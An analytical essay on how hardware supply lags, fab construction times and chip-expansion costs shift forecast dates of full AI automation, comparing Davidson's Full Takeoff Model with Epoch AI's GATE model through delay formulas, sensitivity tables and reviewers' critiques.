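Let h be the hardware growth that manufacturers have planned for and d the faster growth that buyers suddenly want. For L years, supply continues to grow at h, and only then can it grow at d. Compared with a world where chips are available on demand,

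delay = L × (d − h) ÷ (s + d)

A supply lag causes no delay if buyers want hardware to grow only as fast as its existing trend. Suppose that trend is half an order of magnitude a year and buyers want a full one. If chips were available on demand, closing a gap of 8 orders of magnitude would take 5.3 years. If supply takes two years to respond, roughly the time needed to upgrade a fab, closing the gap takes six years, a delay of eight months. If supply takes five years to respond, closing the gap takes seven. Both are sooner than the eight years it would take on the old trend, so the lag removes only part of the speedup.

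A small gap also limits the delay, because developers can close it before any new fabs open. With a gap of 3 and a five-year response, they reach the requirement after three years, compared with two if chips were available on demand. The lag delays them by one year, and a ten-year response would delay them no further.

Demand exceeded supply in 2026. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. But unmet demand was probably moderate. Suppose the leading companies could no longer increase their share of the world's chips and still wanted to quadruple their computing power each year, while manufacturers had planned for it to triple. With s at 0.5, each year of lag would then delay full automation by about six weeks. If manufacturers had planned for it to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the delay would be about two months per year of lag.

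Money may limit such a surge before factories do. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. A supply lag adds little delay in a forecast without such a surge, though growth in that forecast may still be slow because budgets run out.

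The Full Takeoff Model assumes a surge of this kind at wake-up. In the model, hardware can respond slowly even without construction delays, because Davidson ties improvements in chips to cumulative spending on hardware research, not to the current year's budget. If the yearly budget's growth rate rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10%.

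### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat s and h as independent, but researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the calculated delays are probably too small. If halving hardware growth also halves algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a gap of 3 takes six years and a gap of 8 takes 16. These delays of three and eight years are three times as long as those in the table. A one-year pause would delay full automation by up to a year instead of six months, since algorithms would stall along with hardware.

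The formulas also leave out AI's help with its own development, and this mostly makes the delays too large. In Davidson's illustration, developers speed up as the remaining distance shrinks, moving twice as fast when half the distance is left, so they cross the whole distance in half the time it would take at their starting speed. With a gap of 8, they arrive in four years instead of eight. Halving hardware growth still lengthens the wait by a third, but that is now only 1.3 years, compared with 2.7 in the table.

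After an early pause, developers follow the same accelerating path as before, about six months later, so feedback does not shorten this delay in the same way. A pause close to the arrival of full automation could cause a shorter delay if AI by then speeds up algorithms more than it speeds up chip production.

These two omissions are hard to separate in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. His calculation, which allows for this, puts AI's share below 50%. If he is right, some of the acceleration that appears to come from AI depends on a growing supply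 of chips, and a hardware lag would slow it too.

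## What does the Full Takeoff Model show when hardware lags change?

The formulas above use a fixed hardware growth rate. In the Full Takeoff Model, the rate changes over time because Davidson derives it from research on better chips, spending on chips, and the stock of chips already in use. All three respond slowly when demand rises, and research, rather than factory construction, is the slowest.

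### How the model limits hardware

At each time step, Davidson's simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, determines which tasks AI can now automate, and updates algorithms, chip quality and spending for the next step.

Davidson modeled chip quality by fitting a curve to historical data. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research between 2006 and 2022 brought 5.2 doublings in the computations a graphics processor performs per dollar. If cumulative spending grew as fast as yearly research budgets do after wake-up, computations per dollar would double every nine months, compared with about every three years when Davidson wrote. But cumulative spending responds slowly to larger budgets, so he estimates that chips would take more than ten years to start improving at the new rate. This is the longest hardware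 lag in the model, and it would exist even if fabs took no time to build. Davidson worries that he made the lag too long, since investors might double research budgets at once, but he also doubts that the field could use so much extra money well.

Davidson sets a delay of one year between a chip's design and its commercial release. The model's interactive website also offers a conservative value of 2.5 years, his estimate of the time needed to build a new fab, and an aggressive value of zero, for designs that existing production lines can print immediately. Davidson explained on a forum that one year was an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. That average is right if 40% of improvements need a new fab and each fab takes 2.5 years. If a fab takes three to five years, as TSMC's C.C. Wei said in 2026, the share would have to be 20% to 33%.

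The forum reader also asked whether the model has a separate delay for making a new chip in quantity. It doesn't, but Davidson pointed out that manufacturers still need months or years to make enough copies for a new chip to matter. The model captures this by adding each year's production to a stock:

computing capacity next year = capacity this year + (world output × share spent on chips × computations per dollar)

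Because one year's production is only part of the stock, the stock speeds up later than production does. Suppose the computing power of newly made chips has been growing at 30% a year and the rate jumps to 45%. The stock's growth rate takes about two years to cover half of that rise. The stock ends up 0.18 orders of magnitude below where it would have been if its own growth had jumped at once, a delay of about six months when effective compute grows by a third of an order of magnitude a year. Davidson likewise found that distinguishing the stock from production makes the transition only slightly slower. His equation ignores chips wearing out. It also counts all chips together, not just those suited to AI, which he calls a weakness.

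Fab construction times affect the model mainly through the growth rate of chip spending. Davidson estimated how fast the world could expand chip production with maximum effort, but found no close precedent. Semiconductor revenue had grown 6% to 18% a year, and TSMC's revenue 14% to 29%. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year, but ordinary factories could switch to munitions and can't switch to advanced chips. For fabs, he imagined that the staff of each one could help build another, doubling the number of fabs in the time it takes to build one. Construction times of two to five years then give annual growth of 14% to 35%, which he thought optimistic. He settled on 22% by averaging the ranges he drew from TSMC, munitions and fab construction, and said he would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. These rates compound continuously, so at 22% spending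 is 25% higher after one year and doubles in about three.

Davidson describes production, rather than money, as the limit. He notes that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia's data centre business sold only about $10 billion worth a year. A buyer determined to spend that much would have had to take chips much less suited to AI. Davidson therefore tries to count real quantities, so the model does not record an expansion when buyers bid up the price of the same chips.

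AI itself can loosen the limit. Davidson adds any increase in the world economic growth rate to the growth rate of chip spending. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 5%, chip spending grows at 24% instead of 22%. By his calculation, AI's contribution exceeds the original 22% once AI performs about 45% of cognitive tasks, or somewhat more after he allows for bottlenecks. Chip production would then double about every 19 months, which is less than the shortest fab construction time in his evidence. Davidson still calls the assumption conservative, since companies would probably direct AI towards chip manufacturing before most other industries. He may be right about that priority, but faster economic growth does not remove the time needed to build a fab and install its machines.

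Finally, the model caps global spending on chips at 10% of world output, about $10 trillion a year at the time of the report. To get this figure, Davidson started from the 60% of world output that goes to wages, since AI might eventually take over that work, and cut it heavily to allow for other costs. The semiconductor industry had revenue of about $550 billion, so at 22% growth it would need 13 years to reach $10 trillion. Most simulated futures reach full automation within 13 years of wake-up. A separate cap limits spending on hardware research to 1% of world output in the summary and 3% in the full report.

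### The 2023 results

With Davidson's uncertainty about every input included, the simulated dates varied widely around a median of 2043. A tenth of the simulations reached full automation of cognitive tasks by 2029, and a fifth by 2032. A fifth had not reached it by 2070, and 11% had not by 2100. The transition from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks took a median of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about the training requirement, and little of it from chip factories.

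The best-guess run, which uses one preferred value for each input, gives a better idea of how much delay the hardware limits cause. In this run, AI that can perform all cognitive tasks needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives two estimates of how long it would take to close that gap without help from AI. A rough calculation with rising budgets gave eight years. The full simulation gave 12 because it includes bottlenecks and complications that the rough calculation ignored, probably including the one-year chip delay, the gradual growth of the hardware stock, and duplicated research effort.

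Those lags can therefore account for at most about four years. When Davidson let AI automate research and production, the 12 years fell to five. If AI's help shortened the lags in the same proportion, they would account for less than two years. The exact figures are uncertain, since the full report gives 14 years instead of 12 for the run without AI's help.

In the report's other scenarios, AI's help shortens the transition from 46.5 years to 27 with conservative inputs, and from 0.9 years to 0.4 with aggressive ones. A one-year hardware lag would lengthen the conservative transition by a small fraction and could more than double the aggressive one, if new hardware were needed in that short time. But in the aggressive case, developers make much of the progress by using a larger share of existing chips for one training run, which does not require new fabs.

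### How far the date moves when one input changes

Epoch AI published an analysis of which inputs matter most as one of four reports on the model's website. Its post announcing the site describes this report as a "superficial sensitivity analysis" and gives no figures, but Davidson's summary gives figures for some of the changes.

Given the same training requirements as the Full Takeoff Model, Cotra's framework gives a median of 2053. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between the two to AI speeding up its own development, and about two years to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. That spending grows faster in his model because the run takes a larger share of the world's chips and because total chip spending keeps doubling every three years. In Cotra's framework, its growth slows to 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion. Going from nearly flat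 budgets to Davidson's limit on chip production thus moves the date by only about two years. Davidson also estimates that a less cautious assumption about the pace of algorithmic progress would bring the date forward by two to five years.

The effect of the other hardware inputs can be estimated by hand with the delay formulas from the previous section, though these estimates are not output from the Full Takeoff Model. Crossing four orders of magnitude in 12 years is 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's growth rates add up to the same number, with about 0.10 from chip spending, 0.10 from better chips and 0.13 from better algorithms. AI's help then makes the whole crossing about 2.4 times faster.

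If chip spending grows at 10% instead of 22%, the total speed falls to 0.28 and the crossing takes 14.2 years instead of 12. With AI's help, the 2.2-year delay shrinks to about 11 months. Spending growth of 40% shortens the crossing by about as much.

The chip delay affects only progress from better chips, which is about 30% of the total at these rates. Lengthening the delay from 1 year to 2.5 years therefore sets progress back about five months. If the larger research budgets have taken full effect by then, better chips account for about 60% of progress and the setback grows to 11 months.

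A higher training requirement instead postpones wake-up itself, before AI can help much. In the median simulation, wake-up comes in 2036 at roughly 5 × 10^30 effective FLOP, while the largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24. Each order of magnitude in between takes a little over two years, so raising or lowering the requirement by three orders of magnitude moves the date by about seven years.

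| Input (best guess) | Faster setting | Estimated effect | Slower setting | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement (10^36 FLOP) | 10^33 | 7 years earlier | 10^39 | 7 years later |
| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of research (1.25) | 2.5 | 17 months earlier | 0.6 | 15 months later |
| Yearly growth of chip spending after wake-up (22%) | 40% | 11 months earlier | 10% | 11 months later |
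| Delay from chip design to release (1 year) | None | 4 to 7 months earlier | 2.5 years | 5 to 11 months later |
| Cap on chip spending (10% of world output) | 20% | None | 5% | None |

Trent Kannegieter, a reader who tested the best-guess inputs on the website for *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, got full automation in 2040. The slow and fast settings for chip spending move that date to about 2041 and 2039. Changing the chip delay moves it by less than a year in either direction, and changing the training requirement moves it to 2033 or 2047. The software estimate covers only the years after AI can perform 20% of tasks, which is one reason it is smaller than Davidson's two to five years.

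The slow response of hardware research does not appear in the table because no single setting removes it. If chips began to improve at the new rate immediately after wake-up, they would add 0.38 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.10. The crossing would take about 6.5 years without AI's help and a little under three with it, a saving of up to two years. This estimate is probably too high, since the 12-year simulation already includes some acceleration in hardware. It still suggests that how fast researchers improve chips has more effect in the model than the year they spend getting a design into production.

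Davidson's sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their defaults. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer answering Davidson's questions objects that this can mislead, because an input's importance can depend on the others. For example, Davidson thinks the distance between 20% and 100% of tasks could be anything from one order of magnitude to eight. Slow growth in chip spending delays the date by about three months if the distance is one order of magnitude and by nearly two years if it is eight. The reviewer proposed averaging each input's effect over many settings of the others and measuring the effect of changing inputs in pairs.

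The reviewer also judged that the distance between 20% and 100% is probably the model's most important input, and that some of Davidson's evidence for it was the wrong kind. For example, Davidson looked at how much extra computation takes an AI from weak to strong play in a single game. The relevant difference is between the easiest and the hardest paid work, which could be much larger. If the reviewer is right, hardware limits also cause longer delays, because a permanent slowdown adds more time over a longer distance.

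Changing how much computation the hardest tasks need can also change when investors wake up in the model. Davidson assumes that the step from 1% to 20% of tasks spans half as many orders of magnitude of computation as the step from 20% to 100%. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson thought, and leaves the 20% threshold alone. The distance from 20% to 100% grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the model lowers the requirement for 1% of tasks from 10^30 to 10^28.5 FLOP. Wake-up then comes about 2.5 years earlier, and growth in chip production speeds up earlier too, even though no assumption about chips or investors has changed. Users who want to isolate the effect of a supply lag therefore need to check whether wake-up has moved.

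### Critics who expect longer lags

The reader who asked about the one-year delay suggested that it was too short for a period of rapid progress, because chip makers might need new fabs and the companies that make the machines for those fabs might need new factories. Davidson agreed that this could lengthen the delay, and added that longer hardware delays would make software progress more important relative to hardware. Under the formula, even an extreme case postpones full automation only moderately. If every improvement needed a new fab and each fab took five years, the hardware delay would be four years longer than Davidson assumed, and full automation would come between 14 months and two and a half years later.

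A war over Taiwan would be a much larger shock. Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion would set the timeline back by 20 months, the time another company would need to match TSMC's technology. His review cites prediction markets that gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, which implies an expected delay of eight months. One commenter thought the risk would matter mostly over the next five years, because the United States was building comparable fabs. Davidson did not dispute the estimate in his reply to the review.

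The 20-month estimate could be too high or too low. If chips stopped improving and growing in number for 20 months but algorithms kept their pace, full automation would come only about 12 months later at Davidson's growth rates, in which hardware supplies 60% of progress. But the estimate covers only the time needed to match TSMC's technology, not to replace its output. If rivals needed the three to five years that Wei gives for building and ramping up a new fab, and hardware growth stopped for that long, the delay would be two to three years.

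Kannegieter's largest numerical claim is that a stronger penalty for duplicated research moves the modeled date from 2040 to 2045. When many teams work on the same problem at once, some of their work overlaps, so Davidson uses an exponent to reduce the benefit of added research effort. At his default of 0.7, doubling the effort brings about 62% more progress. Kannegieter argued for a much stronger penalty and tested an exponent of 0.1, at which doubling the effort brings only 7% more. A commenter who tried the same change found a delay of three years with his own preferred inputs and two years with the aggressive ones. A stronger penalty also lengthens the wait between a larger research budget and better chips.

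That five-year figure is probably too high. Kannegieter changed only the penalty, to isolate its effect, so chips improve more slowly in his version of the model in the past as well as the future. But the historical record of chip improvement is fixed. As Davidson explains in the full report, if researchers wasted more effort than he thought, the effort that succeeded must have been more productive. These two corrections cancel when he projects past growth forward, leaving only the longer wait after budgets change.

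Davidson gave other reasons in his reply. He had based his growth rates for research on how quickly the number of people in a field can grow, so they already exclude money that only raises salaries. New human researchers may be less able on average than those already in the field, but extra copies of an AI system would not be. If duplication is severe, a developer gains more by running fewer copies faster. He accepted that his penalty might still be too small.

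The two agreed more about economic growth. Kannegieter argued that automation would raise world output by less than the model predicts, leaving less money for chips and research. Davidson called his own assumptions about output "aggressive and unrealistic", but doubted that they changed the result much. He thought that the share of output invested matters far more than the total, and that a delay in the economic benefits would be serious mainly if it made investors wake up later. In the model, a later wake-up postpones the whole expansion of chip production, whereas a longer chip delay postpones only the gains from new designs.

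The reviewer's objection about lags in adopting AI also applies to hardware. Davidson's model leaves out the time organisations need to adopt new AI systems, and he compensates by assuming a shorter distance between partial and full automation. The reviewer pointed out that growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between an invention and its use shrinks towards zero. The one-year chip delay does not shrink as AI takes over research, so it sets a minimum time for each round of better chips. Algorithms have no such minimum in the model, and AI could keep improving them between chip generations.

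The reviewer also questioned the assumption that gains from algorithms and hardware simply multiply. Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of neural network. Transformers gained more from each increase in computation, so their advantage grew with the size of the training run. Each order of magnitude of hardware used on transformers was worth 1.18 orders of magnitude used on the older design. If three more such advances came, each order of magnitude would be worth about 1.6. At Davidson's rates, a one-year stop in hardware growth would then cause a delay of about 8.5 months instead of seven. The evidence is a single comparison of two designs, and the same advances would also bring full automation sooner.

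### Chip spending since 2023

Companies have bought AI chips much faster than Davidson expected. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while computations per dollar have improved about 1.5 times a year. These estimates imply that spending on AI chips has grown roughly 70% a year, compared with 25% in the model after wake-up. At 70% a year, spending increases tenfold in a little over four years.

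In his report, Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited forecasts of 15-fold growth by 2030, which would be $300 billion. Epoch AI expects the industry to invest about $1 trillion in 2027. Even if only half of that goes to chips, the market will have passed $300 billion three years early.

The surge also came much earlier than the model's typical wake-up. Investors had woken up by mid-2026 in only about a tenth of the simulations. Investment can surge before AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, the trigger Davidson chose, and investors seem to have acted on what they expected AI to do. An earlier start matters more than a faster rate because it brings forward everything that follows. The earlier start is one reason his model gives a much earlier date with newer data.

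The limit on total chip production looks better. Davidson's 22% refers to how fast the world can increase production of all chips, while much of the growth in AI chips has come from wafers that used to go into phones and personal computers. The AI chip market was growing at about 30% when he wrote, but he gave that figure little weight because he thought AI chips were displacing others on existing production lines. A better comparison is TSMC's total revenue, which the company expected to rise about 44% in 2026. That is 36% a year in the continuous terms Davidson uses, near the top of his plausible range of 10% to 40%. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, so the number of chips is probably growing more slowly.

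Davidson's estimate of how quickly manufacturers can expand has therefore held up better than his estimate of how quickly AI companies could get chips. The model can't represent the difference because it does not separate AI chips from other chips. The two rates will converge as AI companies run out of wafers to take from other customers. If total chip production then grows by 25% to 49% a year (Davidson's central guess and the top of his range) and computations per dollar keep improving at their recent rate, the total computing power of the AI chips made each year will grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 annually. That is 0.27 to 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, down from about 0.4 today.

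## What does GATE show when chips become harder to add?

Davidson's model limits how fast chip spending can grow, regardless of what buyers would pay. In GATE, the planner can add chips at any speed if it pays enough, and new chips start working at once. Making chips harder to add in GATE therefore means raising the cost of adding them quickly, and the effect on the date of full automation depends on how much the planner is willing to pay.

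### The price of adding chips quickly

*GATE* calculates the extra cost of adding chips quickly with the adjustment-cost formula above, which depends on an exponent, χ, and a timescale in years, a. A separate equation adds the new chips to the stock each year and subtracts the 30% that wear out. Neither includes a delay between paying for a chip and using it.

Turning the cost equation around gives the expansion that a budget can buy. If y is yearly spending as a multiple of what the installed stock would cost at ordinary prices, the planner adds a share x of the stock:

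x = [(1 + χ·a·y)^(1/χ) − 1] ÷ a

With the default exponent of four and timescale of two years, spending the stock's full value adds 37% to it. Spending ten times its value adds 100%, a hundred times adds 216%, and a thousand times adds 423%. At these levels, spending ten times as much roughly doubles the pace of expansion.

Epoch AI lets users vary the exponent from 3 to 5 and the timescale from one to four years. The table shows the average price of the new chips, as a multiple of the ordinary price, when the planner buys as much capacity in one year as it already has.

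| | Timescale of 1 year | Timescale of 2 years | Timescale of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| Exponent of 4 | 3.8 | 10 | 39 |
| Exponent of 5 | 6.2 | 24 | 156 |

The most expensive combination costs 67 times as much as the cheapest, and Epoch AI has little evidence for choosing between them. It took the default timescale from VerWey's data on fab construction. For ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, it uses an exponent of 2 and cites estimates of the timescale from economic data. For chips, it uses an exponent of 4, assuming "substantially steeper costs" because their supply chain is harder to expand. No measurement of how chip prices respond to rapid growth supports that exponent. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer explanation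 of the formula. He also thought that macroeconomists have to start somewhere, and that a definite formula at least gives them something to argue about.

The paper's illustration of the timescale greatly overstates the loss to adjustment costs. It gives a loss of around 70% when the exponent is 2, the timescale is one year, and the planner spends as much as the existing stock is worth. In the equation, that spending adds 73% to the stock, so the loss is 27%. The 70% is probably the share that survives. Losing 70% would take a timescale of almost 16 years, four times the longest that Epoch AI allows. At the default settings, the same spending would lose 63%.

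### Where the formula differs from a factory

GATE tracks the stock of chips but not the factories that make them. In reality, a chip maker can reuse last year's fab, so making the same number of chips again requires no new construction. In GATE, the penalty depends only on how many chips the planner adds relative to the number installed, so replacing the 30% that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price per chip, even when the industry isn't growing.

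The penalty also does not depend on the size of the existing stock. Doubling the stock costs ten times the ordinary price whether it is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion. Doubling the larger stock would require far more new fabs and power plants, and fab equipment makers might have to expand first. GATE leaves out the longer waits for larger projects that Epoch AI describes in its article on lead times, so its default settings may be too lenient for the largest expansions.

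The default penalty has been too severe for the recent past. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. With a 30% loss of old chips, the planner would have had to add chips equal to 190% of the existing stock, at about 35 times the ordinary price. If growth compounds continuously through the year, the price is still 15 times the ordinary one. The actual price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Rental prices are an imperfect guide to the price of new chips, and GATE's ordinary price, based on $40,000 for an Nvidia H100, may already include a scarcity premium, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain.

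A better explanation is that chip makers diverted wafers from phones and personal computers to AI. GATE measures expansion against the stock of AI chips alone, so it treats this shift in existing production as if it required building many new fabs. The supply of wafers left to divert is now running out, so GATE's expansion penalty may become more realistic as AI companies come to depend on new fabs.

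GATE also lacks the slowest lag in Davidson's model, which arises because chip improvements there depend on cumulative research spending. In GATE, the pace of improvement depends on the current year's research budget and the quality chips have already reached. A larger budget therefore speeds up progress at once, but only a little. Doubling the budget raises the pace by about 10%, and multiplying it by 100 raises the pace 1.9-fold.

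### How the planner buys its way past the lags

Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* reported that, even with conservative assumptions about research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the post appeared, and much of it is spent before AI earns anything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, divided between chips and research.

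The planner spends so much because full automation is so valuable. Potlogea and Ho note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that. If spending $10 trillion brought full automation forward by a year, the planner could easily recover the money.

The cost equation also makes it cheaper to start early. Suppose the planner wants to double the stock and, for simplicity, no chips wear out. Doubling it in one year costs ten times the value of the original stock, while doubling it over two years, with 41% growth in each, costs about three times that value. The planner foresees the payoff from AI, so it can start early and avoid the highest prices.

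At GATE's starting values, much larger computing budgets add proportionally fewer chips. The model begins with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI systems. At the ordinary price of a dollar per 10^18 FLOP a year, that stock would cost $10 billion. The default computing budget at the start of 2025 is $200 billion, which is 20 times the value of the stock and would add 128% to it in a year. A budget of $10 trillion, a little less than a tenth of world output, would add 423%. The planner would pay about 240 times the ordinary price and receive chips normally worth $42 billion.

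Nobody could make that purchase in reality. A limit on fab capacity would stop the expansion at the number of chips factories could make, even if the planner had money to buy more.

The starting stock is also small. Epoch AI reduced an estimate of about 10^29 for the world's total to 10^28, reasoning that AI developers could not use every chip. Judging by its later estimates, the world had roughly 4.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2025, worth about $180 billion at GATE's price. Spending $10 trillion would expand a stock of that size by about 180% in the first year. The small stock makes the planner's early growth look more dramatic, though a larger stock would start closer to the goal.

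Potlogea and Ho tried to make the planner more cautious. They first assumed that investors capture only part of the benefit of research, which hardly changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, the planner still invests about 15% of world output, down from 24%. If chips receive the same share of the budget as before, this cut slows the first year's expansion by only about 12%, because most of the money removed had covered the extra cost of expanding quickly.

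The GATE paper gives no definite explanation for why the model's figures exceed real investment by so much. It suggests that companies may fear regulation or heavy taxes, that nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work, or that the model omits something investors can see. It doesn't list factory capacity, which could explain part of the difference, because an investor has no reason to commit $25 trillion to an industry that can't turn the money into chips.

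The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin also doubted the speed of the default run, in which world output grows 23% in 2027. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), both put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand. Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% is extremely unlikely. Fradkin doubted that the world could overcome all the obstacles to expanding production in two years, and gave housing and clinical trials as examples. This objection is about the whole economy rather than chips in particular, but it concerns the same assumption, that enough investment can overcome almost any physical limit within a few years.

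### Why the heat ceiling cannot stand in for a factory limit

GATE has one hard limit on computing capacity. Lowering it does not imitate a shortage of fabs, because the limit is much too high and applies to the wrong quantity.

To get the default heat ceiling of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, Epoch AI multiplied the best energy efficiency that conventional chips could reach, about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, by 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year, about 5 × 10^22 joules. Usable capacity approaches the ceiling gradually:

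usable capacity = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ limit)

The world loses the use of about 1% of its chips when the installed stock, Q, reaches 1% of the limit, and half of them when the stock equals the limit.

The lowest ceiling that Epoch AI offers is 8.6 × 10^34 FLOP a year, based on a pessimistic estimate of chip efficiency and the assumption that computing uses as much energy as the whole world does today. Even without better algorithms, this would allow a training run of 10^34 FLOP in a year, which is enough for full automation under GATE's defaults if the system does extra computation on each task. The ceiling therefore can't delay the first fully capable system at any setting in its range, unless the user also raises the training requirement.

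Fabs limit how many chips a manufacturer can make in a year, whereas the heat ceiling applies to the total number of chips in use. If factories produced a fixed number of chips each year and 30% of the stock wore out annually, the stock would level off at 3.3 years' worth of production. That level would rise as companies opened new fabs. GATE cannot represent this because it has no limit on yearly additions.

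Epoch AI lists chip manufacturing capacity, electricity and other infrastructure as future work, and says that including such limits "could substantially affect both the timing and degree of AI deployment".

### The sensitivity test that is missing

No published run of GATE appears to vary the exponent or the timescale. The technical paper suggests using the exponent to explore severe supply problems, or a breakthrough in chip manufacturing that makes expansion cheap, but it reports no results for either. The launch post announced a follow-up paper on the model's predictions "in the near future", and Epoch AI's documentation still lists a sensitivity analysis as planned.

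The documentation lists the settings that have mattered most in Epoch AI's experience: the training requirement, the returns to research on hardware and software, and the "FLOP gap", which is the range of effective compute over which AI goes from automating a few tasks to automating all of them. Adjustment costs are not on the list, which suggests that changing them affects the results less. But the list is an impression from using the model, and Epoch AI gives no figures.

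Benzell and Fradkin changed two of the listed settings on the website. When Fradkin reduced the FLOP gap from 55% of the remaining distance to 40%, full automation came a bit later and the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. When Benzell raised the training requirement to its maximum of 10^41 FLOP, world output still grew by 10% in 2030. They mainly wanted to see how quickly the economy takes off, and neither change makes chips harder to add.

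GATE's equations allow a rough estimate of the missing test's result. The estimate starts with the default stock and assumes that the planner spends a constant $10 trillion a year on chips. It also assumes that computations per dollar and algorithms improve at GATE's initial rates of 27.5% and 70% a year. Capacity then grows about 2,600-fold in ten years. If nearly all of it went to training, total effective compute would reach almost 10^34 FLOP at the end of 2034. This matches the 2034 arrival date that AI Futures Project reported for GATE's median inputs, though the match may be partly luck.

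The table changes one part of this calculation at a time. The last column shows how far each change shifts the year when effective compute reaches the level the default case reaches after ten years. These are hand calculations, not output from GATE.

| Case | Growth in capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | Estimated shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty (exponent 3, timescale 1 year) | 1,500-fold | 10,000-fold | 20 months earlier |
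| Default penalty (exponent 4, timescale 2 years) | 240-fold | 2,600-fold | None |
| Highest penalty (exponent 5, timescale 4 years) | 28-fold | 240-fold | 2.7 years later |
| Default penalty, larger budget takes effect after 2 years | 110-fold | 2,100-fold | 3 months later |
| Default penalty, capacity can at most double each year | 32-fold | 980-fold | 11 months later |
| Default penalty, capacity can grow at most 1.6-fold each year | 10-fold | 110-fold | 3.2 years later |

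Raising the penalty from its lowest to its highest value delays the modeled date of full automation by more than four years, even though the price of doubling the chip stock in a year rises 67-fold. One reason the effect isn't larger is the planner's huge budget. Even with the highest penalty, $10 trillion more than doubles capacity in the first year.

The two-year wait reduces capacity surprisingly little in the long run. The planner spends only the original $200 billion a year until the larger budget takes effect. Capacity is half that of the default case after five years, but about 80% after ten. It partly catches up because GATE's penalty depends on the size of the stock, so the same $10 trillion buys faster growth when the stock is smaller. A real chip maker that opened its fabs two years late could not recover so easily, since its competitors for machines and engineers would also be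 expanding.

A firm limit on growth causes longer delays. Limiting growth to a doubling each year, which is roughly how fast AI chip output could grow once companies have no more wafers to take from other products, delays full automation by about 11 months. A limit of 1.6 times per year combines Davidson's 22% limit on growth in chip spending, which compounds to 25% over a year, with GATE's rate of improvement in chips. It delays full automation by more than three years, longer than the highest price penalty does. In both cases, the planner can't buy faster growth at any price.

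The estimates leave out several features of GATE. In the model, algorithmic progress slows as efficiency approaches a maximum of 10,000 times the starting level, which would lengthen all the delays. A larger research budget would speed up that progress and shorten the delays. The planner would also change its spending when chips became more expensive, and its budget would grow as AI raised world output. Golub expected taxes, subsidies and similar distortions to investment to have potentially large effects on timelines, because each year's investment affects the next. Making it more expensive to add chips quickly would also change investment, so a full run of GATE could differ considerably from these estimates.

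GATE searches for the planner's best choices by improving a guess step by step, and Epoch AI warns that this search can fail for some combinations of settings. It recommends that users check a result from the website by changing the inputs slightly to see whether the result jumps. This check matters most at the ends of the ranges. A reviewer who tried the website reported that one of his simulations never finished.

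### Can AI make factories faster to build?

That reviewer was the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praised GATE for representing how companies invest AI revenue in more fabs, which he thought it did better than earlier models, including Davidson's. But he couldn't tell whether AI in the model could change how fast companies build fabs, either by automating construction or by finding a way to make chips without the existing supply chain.

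In GATE, the exponent and the timescale stay fixed throughout a simulation, so AI can't shorten construction times. It can only raise world output, which gives the planner more money to spend on faster expansion. In the default settings, the pace of expansion grows with the fourth root of spending, so a tenfold larger budget would only about double it.

Shorter construction times would matter much more. If AI halved GATE's timescale from two years to one, a planner spending 100 times the value of its stock would add 348% to that stock in a year instead of 216%. Matching that with money alone would take about five times the budget. Greenblatt considered GATE's treatment of such possibilities a fatal flaw because it amounts to ignoring what AI could do once it outperformed people. He found even the model's most aggressive preset scenario much slower than his own median expectation.

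His criticism points in the opposite direction from the concern about fab limits. GATE may overstate how much money can achieve in the next few years and understate how fast construction could go once AI can do most of the work. Davidson's model captures some of the later effect, because faster growth in the world economy also speeds up chip spending. Neither model represents the individual steps of building a fab, so neither can show which steps AI would shorten.

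### Where the two models place each limit

Davidson includes most supply limits as restrictions on quantity, while Epoch AI includes them as higher prices.

| Limit | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a fab | Part of the evidence for limiting growth in chip spending to 22% a year; also part of the one-year delay between a chip's design and release, which users can raise to 2.5 years | A two-year timescale that makes fast expansion expensive but imposes no wait |
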